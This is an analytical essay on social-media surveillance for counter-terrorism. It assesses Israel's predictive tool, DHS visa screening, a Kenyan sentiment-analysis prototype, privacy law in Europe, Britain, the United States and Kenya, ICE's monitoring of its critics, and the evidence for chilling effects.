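Elia offered a very different explanation. He said that from 70 Facebook likes he could know more about a person than that person did. If the tool could identify attackers before they had decided to attack, investigators would not expect to find a plan, but then no investigation could show that the tool had been wrong about someone.

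### Did the number of attacks fall?

The agency's monthly totals fell sharply, but most of the fall came before the tool started in mid-January 2016.

| Month | Attacks |
|---|---|
| September 2015 | 218 |
| October 2015 | 601 |
| November 2015 | 317 |
| December 2015 | 237 |
| January 2016 | 165 |
| February 2016 | 149 |
| March 2016 | 116 |
| April 2016 | 110 |
| May 2016 | 84 |

Attacks fell by 73% between October and January. In March there were 116, almost exactly the monthly average for March to July 2015, before the surge. The tool may have sped up the last part of the decline, but when an agency introduces something new during a crisis, things often improve afterwards anyway. The totals are also only a rough measure of the tool's effect, because they include petrol bombings, which it was not designed to prevent.

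Ramati compared the periods before and after activation with a t-test, which compares two averages. He got a p-value of 0.16, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur 16% of the time if the tool had no effect. He suggests that a security agency would read this as an 84% chance that the tool had worked, but a p-value does not give that probability.

The test is not much use here in any case, because its result mostly reflects the October surge, which raised the average for the earlier period and had largely subsided before the tool began. Run on all the monthly totals in the thesis, with February 2016 as the first month after activation, the test gives a p-value of about 0.02, normally considered significant.

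While the tool was in use, the army was also arresting popular inciters, the Palestinian Authority was cooperating more closely, and Israel was withholding work permits from attackers' families. Some commanders credited these measures with ending the violence. Similar surges in July 2017 and October 2022, after the tool's introduction, also rose quickly and then faded.

### Counting attacks that did not happen

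Argaman said in 2017 that the tool had helped stop 1,100 attacks by possible individual terrorists since the violence began. The head of Unit 8200 wrote that it prevented tens of attacks every month. Barbing spoke of hundreds in three years. DB explained that the total is in the thousands if every warning call counts as a prevented attack, and far lower if only arrests count.

Argaman's figure works out to roughly 45 attacks a month over about two years, close to the rate of individual attacks during the first three months of the violence. For the claim to be right, people would have had to keep planning attacks at nearly that rate for two years, with the tool stopping almost all of them. The figure much more likely includes many people who would never have attacked.

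When agents phone a flagged person and he does not attack, the outcome does not show whether he would have attacked without the call. Suppose agents phone 2,000 young men and none of them attacks. If the tool is excellent, the calls may have prevented hundreds of attacks. If it selects people no better than chance, only one or two of the men would have attacked within a few months even without a call. The agency sees the same result in both cases, so if it counts every absence of an attack as a success, it can never find a false positive.

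An agency could learn more by checking how many of the people who attacked after January 2016 had been on the list beforehand, which would show how many the tool missed. It could also compare people who scored just above the threshold for a call with those just below it, although attackers are so rare that the comparison might need many thousands of people. Ramati thinks it unlikely that the agency used any control group.

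DB did not think such precision mattered much. If even one of the thousands they approached would have attacked and did not, he said, that was great. He also believed that the calls and arrests had made people more careful about what they posted, and that this helped reduce the violence. But if people stop posting such things, the tool loses the posts it depends on.

### Screening travellers to the United States

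The US Department of Homeland Security had trouble at an earlier stage, working out which accounts belonged to whom. After the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, two of its agencies began testing social-media screening, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2017). Citizenship and Immigration Services screened people applying for immigration benefits, and ICE began its own trial on visa holders in August 2016.

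The department planned to base wider screening on these trials. But the DHS Office of Inspector General found, in *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor to Ensure Scalability* (2017), that they lacked criteria for measuring performance. In one trial, Citizenship and Immigration Services reported low confidence that the accounts belonged to the applicants. According to Nextgov, the department had never decided what level of confidence would count as success or failure. Another trial searched automatically for travellers' confirmed accounts, and the inspectors could not tell whether finding some was a success.

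The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the trials also did not track whether officers had linked the right accounts to applicants, or determine whether posts should be grounds for refusing entry. Officials therefore could not tell how often the programme was wrong, let alone how many attacks it had prevented. Even if a refusal was correct, they would have faced the same problem as in Israel, because officials rarely learn what a person they turned away would have done.

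Matching accounts to people is harder in visa vetting because applicants have a reason to mislead. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Tread Carefully on Social Media Vetting* points out that a terrorist can give officials a false or incomplete list of accounts, while officials must spend time reading the real accounts that honest applicants supply. The Israeli agency did not depend on such lists because it already held information about households, their computers and their contacts. American officials would not normally have this information about a visa applicant abroad.

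The inspectors recommended clear, measurable objectives, and the department agreed. According to HSToday, the department's four-part plan included numerical and qualitative criteria for judging the software and weekly reports of selected results to a task force. These could show whether the software matched accounts correctly, which is necessary, but not whether reading the accounts helps to find terrorists. The Brennan Center for Justice maintains in *Social Media* (2019), a campaigning overview, that there is little evidence such monitoring is effective.

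## Whether public posts are private in any sense

People who defend social-media monitoring usually answer complaints about privacy by pointing out that the posts are public. Their argument runs like this:

1. The author chose to publish the post.
2. Anyone may therefore read it.
3. A police officer may do whatever anyone else may do.
4. So an officer may read the post.
5. If officers may read one public post, they may collect all of them, by hand or with software.

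For a single post, the first four steps are hard to fault. It would be absurd if a schoolchild could read a tweet announcing a bomb and a police officer could not. There are exceptions, since a post can reveal things about people who never chose to publish anything, such as a stranger in the background of a photograph. Officers can also do more than other readers, such as open a file or visit the author. But neither point is a good reason to stop an officer from reading a tweet. The argument is weaker when it is extended from one post to all of them.

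### From one tweet to five years of tweets

Halima, a hypothetical shopkeeper in Nakuru, Kenya, tweets about four times a day under her own name. An officer reads one of her tweets, a complaint about a flooded road, and scrolls on. He learns no more than any other reader would, and he probably forgets the tweet within hours.

Suppose a man reads a woman's public tweets every morning. After a month he knows when she opens her shop, whom she jokes with and that she is worried about her brother. Every tweet is still public, but it is no longer obvious that anyone may do this. Anyone may walk down a public street, but in many countries a man who followed a woman there every day and took notes could be guilty of stalking.

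Next, the authority stores everybody's posts for five years. That includes about 7,300 of Halima's tweets, though no officer has ever had a reason to be interested in her. If she deletes a tweet she regrets, the authority still has a copy, and the next government will have it too.

Finally, a program searches the stored posts for people of a certain religion, or people whose mood has darkened. Halima has never tweeted about her faith, but she tweets at four in the morning during Ramadan and closes the shop at midday on Fridays, so the program could infer that she is Muslim.

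Aggregation means combining pieces of information that are harmless alone into a record that reveals something none of them does. Inference means working out a fact that the person never stated. Suppose one person in ten in Halima's town is Muslim, and a certain habit is three times as common among Muslims as among other people. Knowing that she has this habit raises the chance that she is Muslim from 10% to 25%. Five independent, equally strong clues raise it to 96%, because the odds start at 1 to 9 and each clue triples them, giving 243 to 9. Real clues overlap, so certainty would grow more slowly, but 7,300 tweets contain far more than five clues.

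Halima published the tweets but not the conclusion drawn from them. She may not have known that anyone could draw it, so her decision to publish cannot count as consent to it. She is worse off if the program is wrong, because the authority then holds a false statement about her religion that she cannot see or correct.

Advertisers aggregate public posts in much the same way as the police. The best reason to forbid only the police from doing so is that advertisers cannot arrest anyone, although arguably advertisers should not do it either. Aggregation is not always intrusive. Al-Shabaab's press account, for example, spoke for an armed group that wanted as many readers as possible, so a complete archive of its tweets would invade hardly anyone's privacy.

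Ngoge's prototype probably stored only one or two tweets from most authors, and it inferred only a crude mood for each. But a police force that ran the same program for years would build up a history of everyone who often used its keywords.

### Software that discards most posts unread

The best case for large-scale monitoring is that software may reduce the intrusion that aggregation causes. In *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Kathleen McKendrick (2019) argues that a program that analyses posts and immediately deletes most of them may intrude less than human watching. It may also intrude less than what she describes as the default approach, storing everything so that an analyst can search it later.

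If the monitor in the earlier example deleted every unflagged post within seconds, nobody would read 99.9% of the posts, and the monitor would keep no record of Halima's flooded road. McKendrick adds that software can be tested. A government can measure a program's precision and recall and use the results to judge whether the intrusion is worth it, which it can hardly do for an officer's hunches.

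She would require an agency to test the program thoroughly before using it, and to keep its access to any kind of data only while that data improves the predictions. Like the National Research Council, she wants an informed person to decide on any action against someone. She considers the program's use disproportionate if it sends too many harmless people to human reviewers. To stop agencies from using counter-terrorism data for other purposes, she also suggests that only approved programs, not analysts typing in names, should be able to search it. She cites a New York police system that combined about 3,000 cameras and number-plate readers. It was often promoted as a counter-terrorism tool, but there were very few examples of its use for that.

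Whether the filter reduces intrusion depends on what it replaces. If an agency already stores everyone's posts, deleting 99.9% of them is an improvement. If it stores none, adding the filter means that a program examines millions of people whom nobody was watching before. The second case is common with social media, because most police forces have never archived all public posts.

Deletion also conflicts with testing, because an agency must keep some unflagged posts to check them for missed threats. McKendrick accepts that developing a program requires historical data, and that collecting this data compromises privacy before anyone knows whether the program will work. An agency could limit the harm to privacy by keeping a small random sample for a short time, but outsiders could not easily check that it had.

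Ngoge's prototype would not meet these conditions because it stored every tweet it collected and Ngoge seems never to have tested it on new ones.

### The European test

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including the United Kingdom, protects private life. A government may interfere with it only if the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and is "necessary in a democratic society". To be necessary, the interference must meet a pressing social need, be proportionate, and be supported by relevant and sufficient reasons. McKendrick explains that a measure must also be suitable, meaning it helps achieve the aim, and must not restrict rights more than the alternatives would. The error rates of terrorism classifiers make it hard to show that they are suitable.

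John Catt, a British man of about 90 who had campaigned for peace since 1948, tested how this applies to things people do in public. He attended demonstrations by Smash EDO, a group that campaigned against an arms factory in Brighton and whose protests sometimes turned violent. Police recorded his attendance in a database on "domestic extremism". Nobody had ever accused him of violence, and the police did not consider him dangerous, but they refused to delete the records.

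British judges disagreed about whether this affected his privacy at all. In 2012 the High Court held that Article 8 did not apply, according to Strasbourg Observers (2019), a blog on European human rights cases. The Court of Appeal found keeping the records unjustified. The Supreme Court then decided that collecting and keeping them was a proportionate interference, as the barrister Dominic Ruck Keene (2019) explains in *Privacy and the peace protestor*.

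In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Catt, about whom the police had kept records. The judges held that merely storing information about someone's private life interferes with it. They accepted that the police had good reason to collect the records, because officers have to gather information before they can judge its value and Catt had repeatedly and publicly sided with a violent group. But they found that the police could not justify keeping the records. Police rules set a minimum retention period of six years and no maximum, and the reviews that were supposed to follow had never led to a deletion. The records also revealed Catt's political opinions, which called for stronger protection.

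The British government argued that deleting the entries would be too much work. The judges replied that a state cannot build a database that is hard to edit and then use that difficulty as an excuse for keeping people's data. In a separate opinion, two of them also thought that the law on police records was too vague from the start, and that it was not decisive whether facts such as a name and address were already "in the public domain".

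Public posts were part of the evidence in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a European Court of Human Rights case. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. An anti-extremism police unit monitoring the internet found a picture of him and stored screenshots of photographs and a video from a public Telegram channel. Officers identified him in less than two days, although nothing in the images named him, and arrested him a week after his protest. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for not giving advance notice of the demonstration.

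The judges accepted that the police had used facial recognition, which the Russian government never denied. They held that the police operation as a whole violated the applicant's right to private life and that punishing him violated his freedom of expression. They relied mainly on the use of facial recognition and the triviality of the offence, so the ruling does not establish that police may never save a screenshot of a public channel.

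Under the Glukhin judgment, watching a public place through a camera that records nothing does not in itself interfere with private life, but making a systematic or permanent record raises the question of interference. Halima's case is closely analogous, so an officer who reads one tweet probably does not interfere with private life, but an authority that stores five years of tweets needs a justification.

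The court has also given McKendrick's argument some support. In a 2021 ruling on Britain's bulk interception of communications, it held that the interference with privacy grows at each stage, from collection through automated searching to reading by an analyst. It did not consider collecting messages and immediately discarding some of them a particularly significant interference. But it still found a violation, partly because no independent body had authorised the interception.

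Independent reviewers can approve monitoring most easily when the selection method is simple. Maria Helen Murphy, a law lecturer, discusses an older German case in SCL's *Algorithmic Surveillance* (2016). Germany's intelligence service had to list its search words in each monitoring order, and a commission approved them. The European judges praised this safeguard. Murphy doubts that such a review would protect anyone when a complex algorithm selects the material and its criteria change as it runs. A commission could easily check Ngoge's keywords, but it could not learn which posts a language model would flag by reading the model's instructions.

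The prototype would have had a problem under the European test because "Allah" was one of its keywords. A police force that collects tweets because they mention God is selecting people largely by religion, and very few of them could have any connection with terrorism. McKendrick describes a similar case in Germany, where the authorities searched for "sleeper" terrorists by selecting people by characteristics such as religious affiliation and comparing them with other databases. The country's constitutional court held that this was unconstitutional without a specific threat.

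If a European police force had run the prototype as Ngoge built it, with no law defining what it could collect and no deletion date, the force would almost certainly have lost a court challenge. A version with a narrow keyword list, independent approval and deletion after a few weeks would have had a much better chance, provided the force could show that it worked.

### What European Union law adds

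EU law on police data partly reflects the argument that public posts are not private. Police may process sensitive data, such as religious beliefs, that people have "manifestly made public", but only when this is strictly necessary. That exception would cover someone who tweets "I am a Muslim". It would not obviously cover Halima, who merely tweeted early in the morning. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled, under the general data protection regulation, that information counts as sensitive if something sensitive can be inferred from it.

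Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban would not have covered Ngoge's prototype, which did not calculate anyone's risk of offending. The Act's rules on emotion recognition would not have applied either, since they cover emotions inferred from biometric data such as faces and voices, not from text.

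The Israeli tool, which scored people on how likely they were to attack, is much closer to what the Act bans. A European police force using such a tool would have to argue that its officers' review of the names rested on facts about a crime, which would be difficult if the people flagged had only posted about martyrs. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so a domestic intelligence service in an EU country could use the tool without breaking the Act, although the Convention and national law would still apply.

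### Monitoring without a legal basis in the Netherlands

The work of the NCTV, the Dutch government's counter-terrorism coordinator, shows how easily monitoring trends turns into following people. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2024), a letter from the justice minister to parliament, the NCTV had monitored the internet since 2006 and from 2009 used a fictitious account to follow developments on Facebook and Twitter. The letter describes the aim as interpreting trends by reading statements that users had themselves made public.

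In April 2021 the newspaper NRC reported that the coordinator's staff had been following particular people, including politicians, activists and radical Muslims, and recording what they did, whom they associated with and what they believed. The trade magazine Security Management, in *NCTV gebruikte nepaccounts op sociale media om burgers te volgen*, summarised NRC's finding that the staff had followed hundreds of citizens and organisations on social media. The coordinator, Pieter-Jaap Aalbersberg, conceded that his staff had no legal basis for profiling people on behalf of municipalities, but maintained that they could lawfully study what people said online.

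The Dutch data protection authority disagreed, and in July 2021 it told the ministry that the internal decree setting out the coordinator's tasks could not serve as a legal basis for processing personal data. All internet monitoring then stopped. A government body needs a law before it can systematically process information about people, even if the information is public, so the authority did not need to decide whether each tweet was private.

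The law that followed came into force on 4 June 2025. It lets the NCTV use public sources to interpret trends, but only to support its coordination of other bodies, and it forbids research aimed at persons or organisations. The text the government put to parliament in September 2023 also barred online tools that use profiling to collect, analyse and combine personal data.

*Toezicht op de coördinatietaak van de NCTV*, the first report by the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the inspectorate that supervises the law, describes how monitoring worked when the law took effect. The NCTV's national crisis centre used a tool that searched X for preset terms and kept only posts from public news accounts. This avoids nearly all of the aggregation problem, because news organisations have little private life to protect. It also excludes the eyewitnesses whose early tweets were the reason for monitoring.

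The inspectorate still rated the risk of unlawful acts as medium to high. Instructions were incomplete, departments applied the safeguards differently, and there was hardly any internal checking. The NCTV had chosen 26 high-priority processes to document and had finished 15 when the law took effect. The inspectorate also found that some work had continued after 2021 without a sufficient legal basis, because officials thought stopping would endanger national security.

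The law would not have allowed the NCTV to use Ngoge's prototype as he intended. A map of the number of angry tweets in each province might count as research into a trend. But the prototype marked individual tweets so that officers could investigate further, and investigating a tweet's author would be research aimed at a person.

The Dutch intelligence services work under a separate law and have wider powers. NL Times' *Dutch intelligence agencies accused of privacy breaches in large-scale data processing* (2026) reports that the services' oversight body found some employees had access to sensitive data without authorisation. The government nevertheless plans to expand these powers. According to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Intelligence watchdogs warn new spy powers threaten rule of law*, the plans would let the services track and collect data on anyone they consider a threat without prior permission.

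### The gap in British law

Since the Catt judgment, British police have to justify keeping records even of public events, and repeated viewing of one person's profile may need authorisation. The intelligence agencies have more freedom. A 2024 law created lighter rules for large datasets in which people have "no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". In deciding whether a dataset qualifies, an agency must consider how far the people in it made the data public themselves.

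That comes close to writing the public-post argument into law. The law has safeguards, including a judge's approval for each category of dataset, but the factors it lists cover the data but not what an agency could infer by combining them. Under those factors, each of Halima's tweets would count as low in privacy, and all 7,300 together might too.

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) describes how the British government exempts the intelligence agencies from many of its rules on AI. The campaign group concludes that the agencies probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships and identify targets, with few guardrails. It pieced this together from leaks, procurement requests and public statements, so the report is stronger evidence of secrecy than of any particular use.

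A British intelligence agency could probably have run the Kenyan prototype under the 2024 law. A police force would have needed a clear policing purpose and limits on how long it kept the tweets, and it would have had trouble justifying "Allah" as a search term.

### American law and protected speech

American constitutional law comes closest to fully accepting the argument that public posts are not private. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court held in Katz v. United States (1967) that it does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public. An officer needs no warrant to read a public tweet, and courts have generally treated collecting many tweets the same way.

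The Supreme Court has accepted the aggregation argument in another setting. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), it ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records from the phone company, because together they reveal so much about the person's life. But Carpenter had not chosen to tell anyone where he was, whereas people choose to post their tweets. The Court also called its decision narrow, and applying it to public posts would be a considerable step.

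The Privacy Act of 1974 gives some protection that the Constitution does not. It forbids federal agencies to keep records "describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment", which include free speech. It makes no exception for speech in public. But an agency may keep such records if a statute expressly authorises them, the person consents, or they are pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity.

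Courts disagree about how long the law enforcement exception lasts. In 2019 a federal appeals court in California ordered the FBI to delete a memo about Eric Garris, who ran an anti-war website, because the bureau could not show that the memo was pertinent to any current law enforcement activity. Like the European judges in Catt, the court treated collecting a record and keeping it as separate acts, each needing its own justification. The federal appeals court in Washington had ruled in 1996 that an agency may keep a record if it was pertinent when the agency collected it.

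The Act protects only American citizens and permanent residents, and it does not cover state or city police. American agencies may collect far more abroad. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel (2026) argues that using language models for this work erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties.

A city police force in the United States could have run Ngoge's prototype without a warrant and without breaking the Privacy Act. A federal agency would have had to justify keeping records of identifiable Americans' speech. It might have been able to do so for a tweet threatening an attack, but it would have struggled to do so for the complaint about grabbed land that the program also stored. A lawsuit claiming that officials had singled out people for their opinions would rely on the First Amendment rather than the Privacy Act.

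### Kenya's data protection law

When Ngoge collected tweets in 2016, Kenya had a constitutional right to privacy but no general law on personal data. The Data Protection Act of 2019 requires organisations to collect personal data from the person concerned, but allows them to get it elsewhere if the person has deliberately made it public. It treats beliefs as sensitive data, with a similar exception for what people have manifestly made public. EU law is similar, and both leave doubt about how the exception applies to beliefs that a program has inferred.

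The Act does not apply to processing that is necessary for national security or the public interest. Regulations made in 2021 define processing for national security broadly, to include processing by the armed forces, the National Intelligence Service or the National Police Service that furthers the body's mandate. The Anti-Terrorism Police Unit, which Ngoge hoped would use a system like his, is part of the police, so it could run the prototype today with hardly any restriction from the Act.

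A student who repeated the experiment would face stricter rules than the police. The Act allows people to use personal data for research but not to publish it in a form that identifies anyone. Ngoge's thesis prints tweets in full, some with coordinates, and anyone can search for a tweet's words and find the account until the author deletes the tweet.

The exemption for security bodies is not quite total, because the same part of the Act requires everyone to process data lawfully and to collect no more than necessary. A police force that collected every tweet containing "Allah", "claim" or "protect" would struggle to show that it had collected only what was necessary. But Kenya's Data Commissioner or a court would first have to find out about the collection.

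## From terrorism to criticism of the government

A monitoring system can obey the privacy rules, make few mistakes and still do harm. An authority that built it to find terrorists may start using it for other purposes, which critics call mission creep. People who expect officials to read their posts may also stop saying lawful things, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Either harm can occur without the other. Agents can secretly turn a system against journalists without silencing anyone until the journalists find out, and people may fall silent because they suspect misuse that never happens.

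Sentiment analysis is unusually easy to redirect to other subjects, because people can be negative about anything. To make Ngoge's prototype track opposition to Kenya's president, an officer would replace "bomb" and "kill" in the search with the president's name and keep the same word lists. With a language model, the officer would change one sentence of the instructions. A program that recognises claims of responsibility for attacks would not work for this purpose, because it has no category for criticism.

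Even as Ngoge built it, the prototype put a red marker on one mild criticism of policy, the "terror fight" tweet.

An authority can also widen what it counts as a threat without changing the software. Outsiders find this harder to notice because the stated purpose stays the same.

### ICE's monitoring of posts about itself

Besides the teams that search for people to deport, ICE pays contractors to look for posts about ICE. The Christian Science Monitor described this programme on 1 December 2026 in *Inside ICE's Plan to Monitor 'all Social Media Activities'*, an investigation with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. ICE says it aims to protect its staff, buildings and operations.

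*UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises the May 2025 work statement for contractors. They must monitor public posts in real time on Facebook, X, Instagram, Reddit, LinkedIn, Snapchat, Bluesky, Pinterest and other platforms. They may take screenshots, search for deleted posts, use facial recognition, work out users' locations and write psychological profiles. They must also track references to ICE, classify posts as positive, neutral or negative towards the agency, and report daily, weekly, monthly and annually, even when they have found nothing.

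The programme predates the present administration. The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025) found that two earlier requests to companies were nearly identical. The first, from 2020, had led to a $5.5 million contract with the defence firm Barbaricum. Baio's *ICE plans to monitor social media for threats and negative comments* dates the second to November 2024, when Joe Biden was still president.

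ICE's statement of objectives for the later request mixes threats with opinions. Each report should include statistics, starting with the "total number of negative references to ICE", followed by separate counts of threats against senior leaders, employees and facilities. When somebody makes a threat, the contractor must look for signs that the person might carry it out. These include posts showing weapons, but also "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies".

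If the software measures sentiment, a count of negative references will include angry posts by ICE's own supporters and mean little. If it measures stance, as Maxwell describes the 2025 version, the count shows how many posts oppose the agency. Company press offices routinely collect such totals, which harm nobody by themselves, but the contractors who produce this one also save screenshots, identify authors and write profiles.

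ICE's *Threat Mitigation and Monitoring* (2025), a notice of 4 June, gave small companies a week to describe their abilities. In September ICE awarded the work to Amivero, a software firm, for up to $8.2 million over three years. HigherGov (2025), a database of federal contracts, estimates that the contract pays for about 16 full-time staff.

That budget is about $2.7 million a year. If Amivero spent all of it on posts from X at the list price of half a cent each, it could buy about 550 million, probably less than a day and a half of X's public posts. So ICE cannot literally be monitoring "all social media activities", the phrase in its documents. The contractors presumably search for the agency, its officials and its buildings by name, and so collect posts that mention ICE, whatever they say about it.

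Under the earlier statement of objectives, contractors may not enter restricted sites, interact with the people they monitor or pose as a real user. But ICE does not tell people that it has collected their posts. According to the Monitor's account of the privacy assessment published in August 2025, people can avoid collection only by not posting or by restricting who can see their posts. People therefore cannot criticise ICE publicly without ending up in its files, except perhaps by leaving out its name.

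### How real the threats are

ICE has a serious reason for the programme. In the earlier document, it wrote that threats against its leaders, staff and buildings, which often started online, had increased over two years and spread to physical attacks on its facilities and employees' homes. In September 2025 a gunman fired on ICE's office in Dallas and killed two detainees. A court convicted an Oklahoma man of threatening on X to kill federal agents, as the Wall Street Journal reporter Hannah Critchfield explained in PBS's *ICE Is Watching* (2026).

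The size of the increase is much less clear. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, says that death threats against officers and their families have risen by 8,000%. That would be 81 times the earlier number, which could mean a rise from 2 to 162 or from 100 to 8,100. In a court declaration, the government instead gave a count of at least 131 incidents of threats and doxxing that ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility investigated from January 2025 to March 2026, or about nine a month, according to Talking Points Memo's *ICE’s Round-the-Clock Digital Dragnet*, which quotes the Journal's reporting.

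Doxxing usually means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can harass them. DHS now also uses the word for posting footage of an officer at work, so some of the 131 incidents may involve no threat and no private information. Even if only half were serious, ICE would have good reason to look for threats, but it could do so without counting negative posts, since its own documents list the two separately.

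### What happened to people who posted

According to Critchfield, contractors look for possible threats and for speech that could disrupt ICE's operations. The second category is very broad. Contractors might, for example, alert agents when a local group that warns people about raids becomes active online.

When ICE cannot identify an author, DHS can send the platform an administrative subpoena, an order for records that needs no judge's approval in advance. EFF's *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (2026) reports that ICE sent nearly 500 of these subpoenas to Meta, Google and Twitter between 2018 and 2020. DHS sent Reddit 21 in the second half of 2025. Over the same months, according to the Journal, DHS asked Reddit to identify 11 accounts that had posted "content critical of federal actions". Reddit objected to every request, and DHS withdrew them.

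Prosecutors have since turned to grand jury subpoenas, which are part of criminal investigations. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* found that some of these required the companies to deliver the records to an ICE office. The Journal identified ten people who had fought either kind of subpoena. Judges upheld four of the grand jury subpoenas, the government abandoned three cases, and three were pending in August 2026. Prosecutors had charged none of the ten.

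One person whom DHS is trying to identify mentioned the agency on Reddit three times in the period the subpoena covered, each time to criticise immigration agents after an officer killed an American citizen.

ICE has also approached people in person. In June 2026 two agents visited Paigelynn Gonyea, a content creator, at the New York polling site where she was working. They said she had doxxed Jonathan Ross, the agent who shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, and asked her to delete a post and sign a warning notice. She refused. Techdirt's *The Fake Free Speech President Has Unleashed ICE On Its Critics* quotes the Journal's account that the agents' file contained her address, date of birth and what looked like a photograph of her at airport security.

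Gonyea says the only relevant post she could find called for Ross to face charges and linked to a newspaper article that named him. DHS says a different post gave his address, and it showed Critchfield a redacted screenshot, but Critchfield could not confirm that the post had existed. Posting Ross's home address would be a legitimate concern, so the case is unclear.

Another New York case is less useful as evidence about monitoring, because ICE did not need software to find the critical message. David Streever had emailed it to the agency's acting director. He is suing because ICE agents went to his home, and later tracked him down on a trip, to give him a similar notice about it.

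ICE says that it investigates only credible threats, and DHS denies that it suppresses speech. Defence lawyers suspect that the investigations are meant to intimidate, partly because there are so many of them and so few charges. That ratio is weak evidence by itself, since most alarming posts turn out to be harmless when police look into them. The withdrawn subpoenas are stronger evidence, because an agency that believed eleven Reddit users were dangerous would probably have defended at least one of its requests.

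The programme is also worrying because the Office of Professional Responsibility runs it. That office used to be known mainly for investigating misconduct by ICE's own agents, and it now investigates people who accuse those agents of misconduct.

### Opinions as warning signs of terrorism

ICE's programme was never a search for terrorists, but a presidential memorandum has brought it closer to counterterrorism. Donald Trump signed *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* on 25 September 2025, two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The memorandum directs the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate networks behind political violence. It lists anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism and anti-Christianity among the ideas it says motivate such violence, and "organized doxing campaigns" among the acts investigators should prioritise.

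The memorandum lists stances that a classifier can look for in posts, although it does not mention sentiment analysis or make any opinion a crime. Many Americans dislike capitalism and hardly any of them are violent, so a search based on these ideas would run into the base-rate problem. The memorandum also matters for people who film immigration raids, because a group that posted videos of officers could become the subject of a terrorism inquiry if investigators adopted DHS's broad meaning of doxxing.

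Visa screening is a much clearer case of mission creep. DHS began its trials of social-media screening to find terrorists. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Will Collect Social Media Handles from Legal Immigrants* (2026), a 2016 DHS briefing reported that, in three of four programmes for screening refugees, social media gave no clear links to security concerns, and in 2021 officials concluded that collecting account names from visa applicants added "no value".

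The screening then expanded and took on a new purpose. In April 2025 Citizenship and Immigration Services announced that it would look for "antisemitic activity" and "anti-Americanism", but it did not define either concretely. It later told officers to treat such views as an "overwhelmingly negative factor" in cases where they have discretion. In February 2026 the administration approved a plan to collect five years of social media account names from the more than three million people a year who apply to change their immigration status. Some applicants must also list the accounts of their parents, spouses and children, including those who are American citizens.

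The programme continued despite its weak results, which may have made it easier to redirect. Officials can rarely show that a post reveals a terrorist, but they can easily find one that criticises the United States. A government has the right to refuse visas to people who support violence. But "anti-American" covers much more than that, and applicants cannot know whether an officer will apply it to an old joke or protest photograph.

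Three unions, led by the United Auto Workers (UAW), which represents many graduate students, sued over this monitoring in October 2025. In *UAW v. Department of State* they allege that the government uses AI to watch what visa holders and other non-citizens say online, with a focus on universities. They want the court to stop the programme and bar officials from relying on records the programme has produced. In early December 2026 the Immigration Policy Tracking Project still listed the case as in litigation and recorded no ruling.

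The unions also have to show that the monitoring harms their members. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people the US Army had watched during political protests argued that the surveillance discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court threw out the case because feeling discouraged was not enough without a specific harm or threat of harm. Evidence about how people behave when they expect surveillance therefore matters in court as well as in research.

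### Evidence that people fall silent

Self-censorship is hard to measure because researchers cannot collect the posts that people decided not to write. The best natural experiment so far began in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed the scale of the agency's internet surveillance. The surveillance had been going on for years, but the number of people who knew about it rose suddenly.

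Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. He took the subjects from a list of keywords that DHS used to monitor social media. Visits fell by about 20% to nearly 30% after June 2013, depending on the comparison, and the longer-term trend turned downwards. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker (2017), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, looked at Google searches in the United States and its 40 largest trading partners. People became less likely to use search terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government.

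These studies record what people did, so they do not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. However, they measure private reading and searching, and people may react differently when they post. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 had also increased interest in terrorism, and some of the later drop could be due to that interest fading.

In *Under Surveillance*, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and asked whether they would comment on it, share it or like it. Some were first reminded that the government monitors the internet. The reminder made people less willing to speak up when they believed that most others disagreed with them, but mainly if they thought the surveillance was justified. Those who objected to surveillance were not noticeably quieter. The experiment suggests that monitoring silences some people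 far more than others, though it measured only what people said they would do about one post.

Surveys give larger numbers but weaker evidence. In October 2013 the writers' association PEN asked more than 500 American writers about surveillance, and 28% said they had cut back on social media or avoided it. The unions' 2025 complaint cites surveys of their own members. Among respondents who knew about the government's programme, more than 60% of UAW members and more than 30% of Communications Workers of America members said they had changed what they did on social media. The rates were higher among non-citizens.

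The union figures cover only members who had heard of the programme and chose to answer. Suppose a union has 10,000 members, 1,000 of them answer, and 600 say they have changed their behaviour. If no other members have changed theirs, the true rate is 6%, not 60%. The survey can also understate the rate, because a frightened visa holder may not want to answer questions about political speech. "Changed" can mean anything from deleting an account to tightening its privacy settings. The unions were also gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

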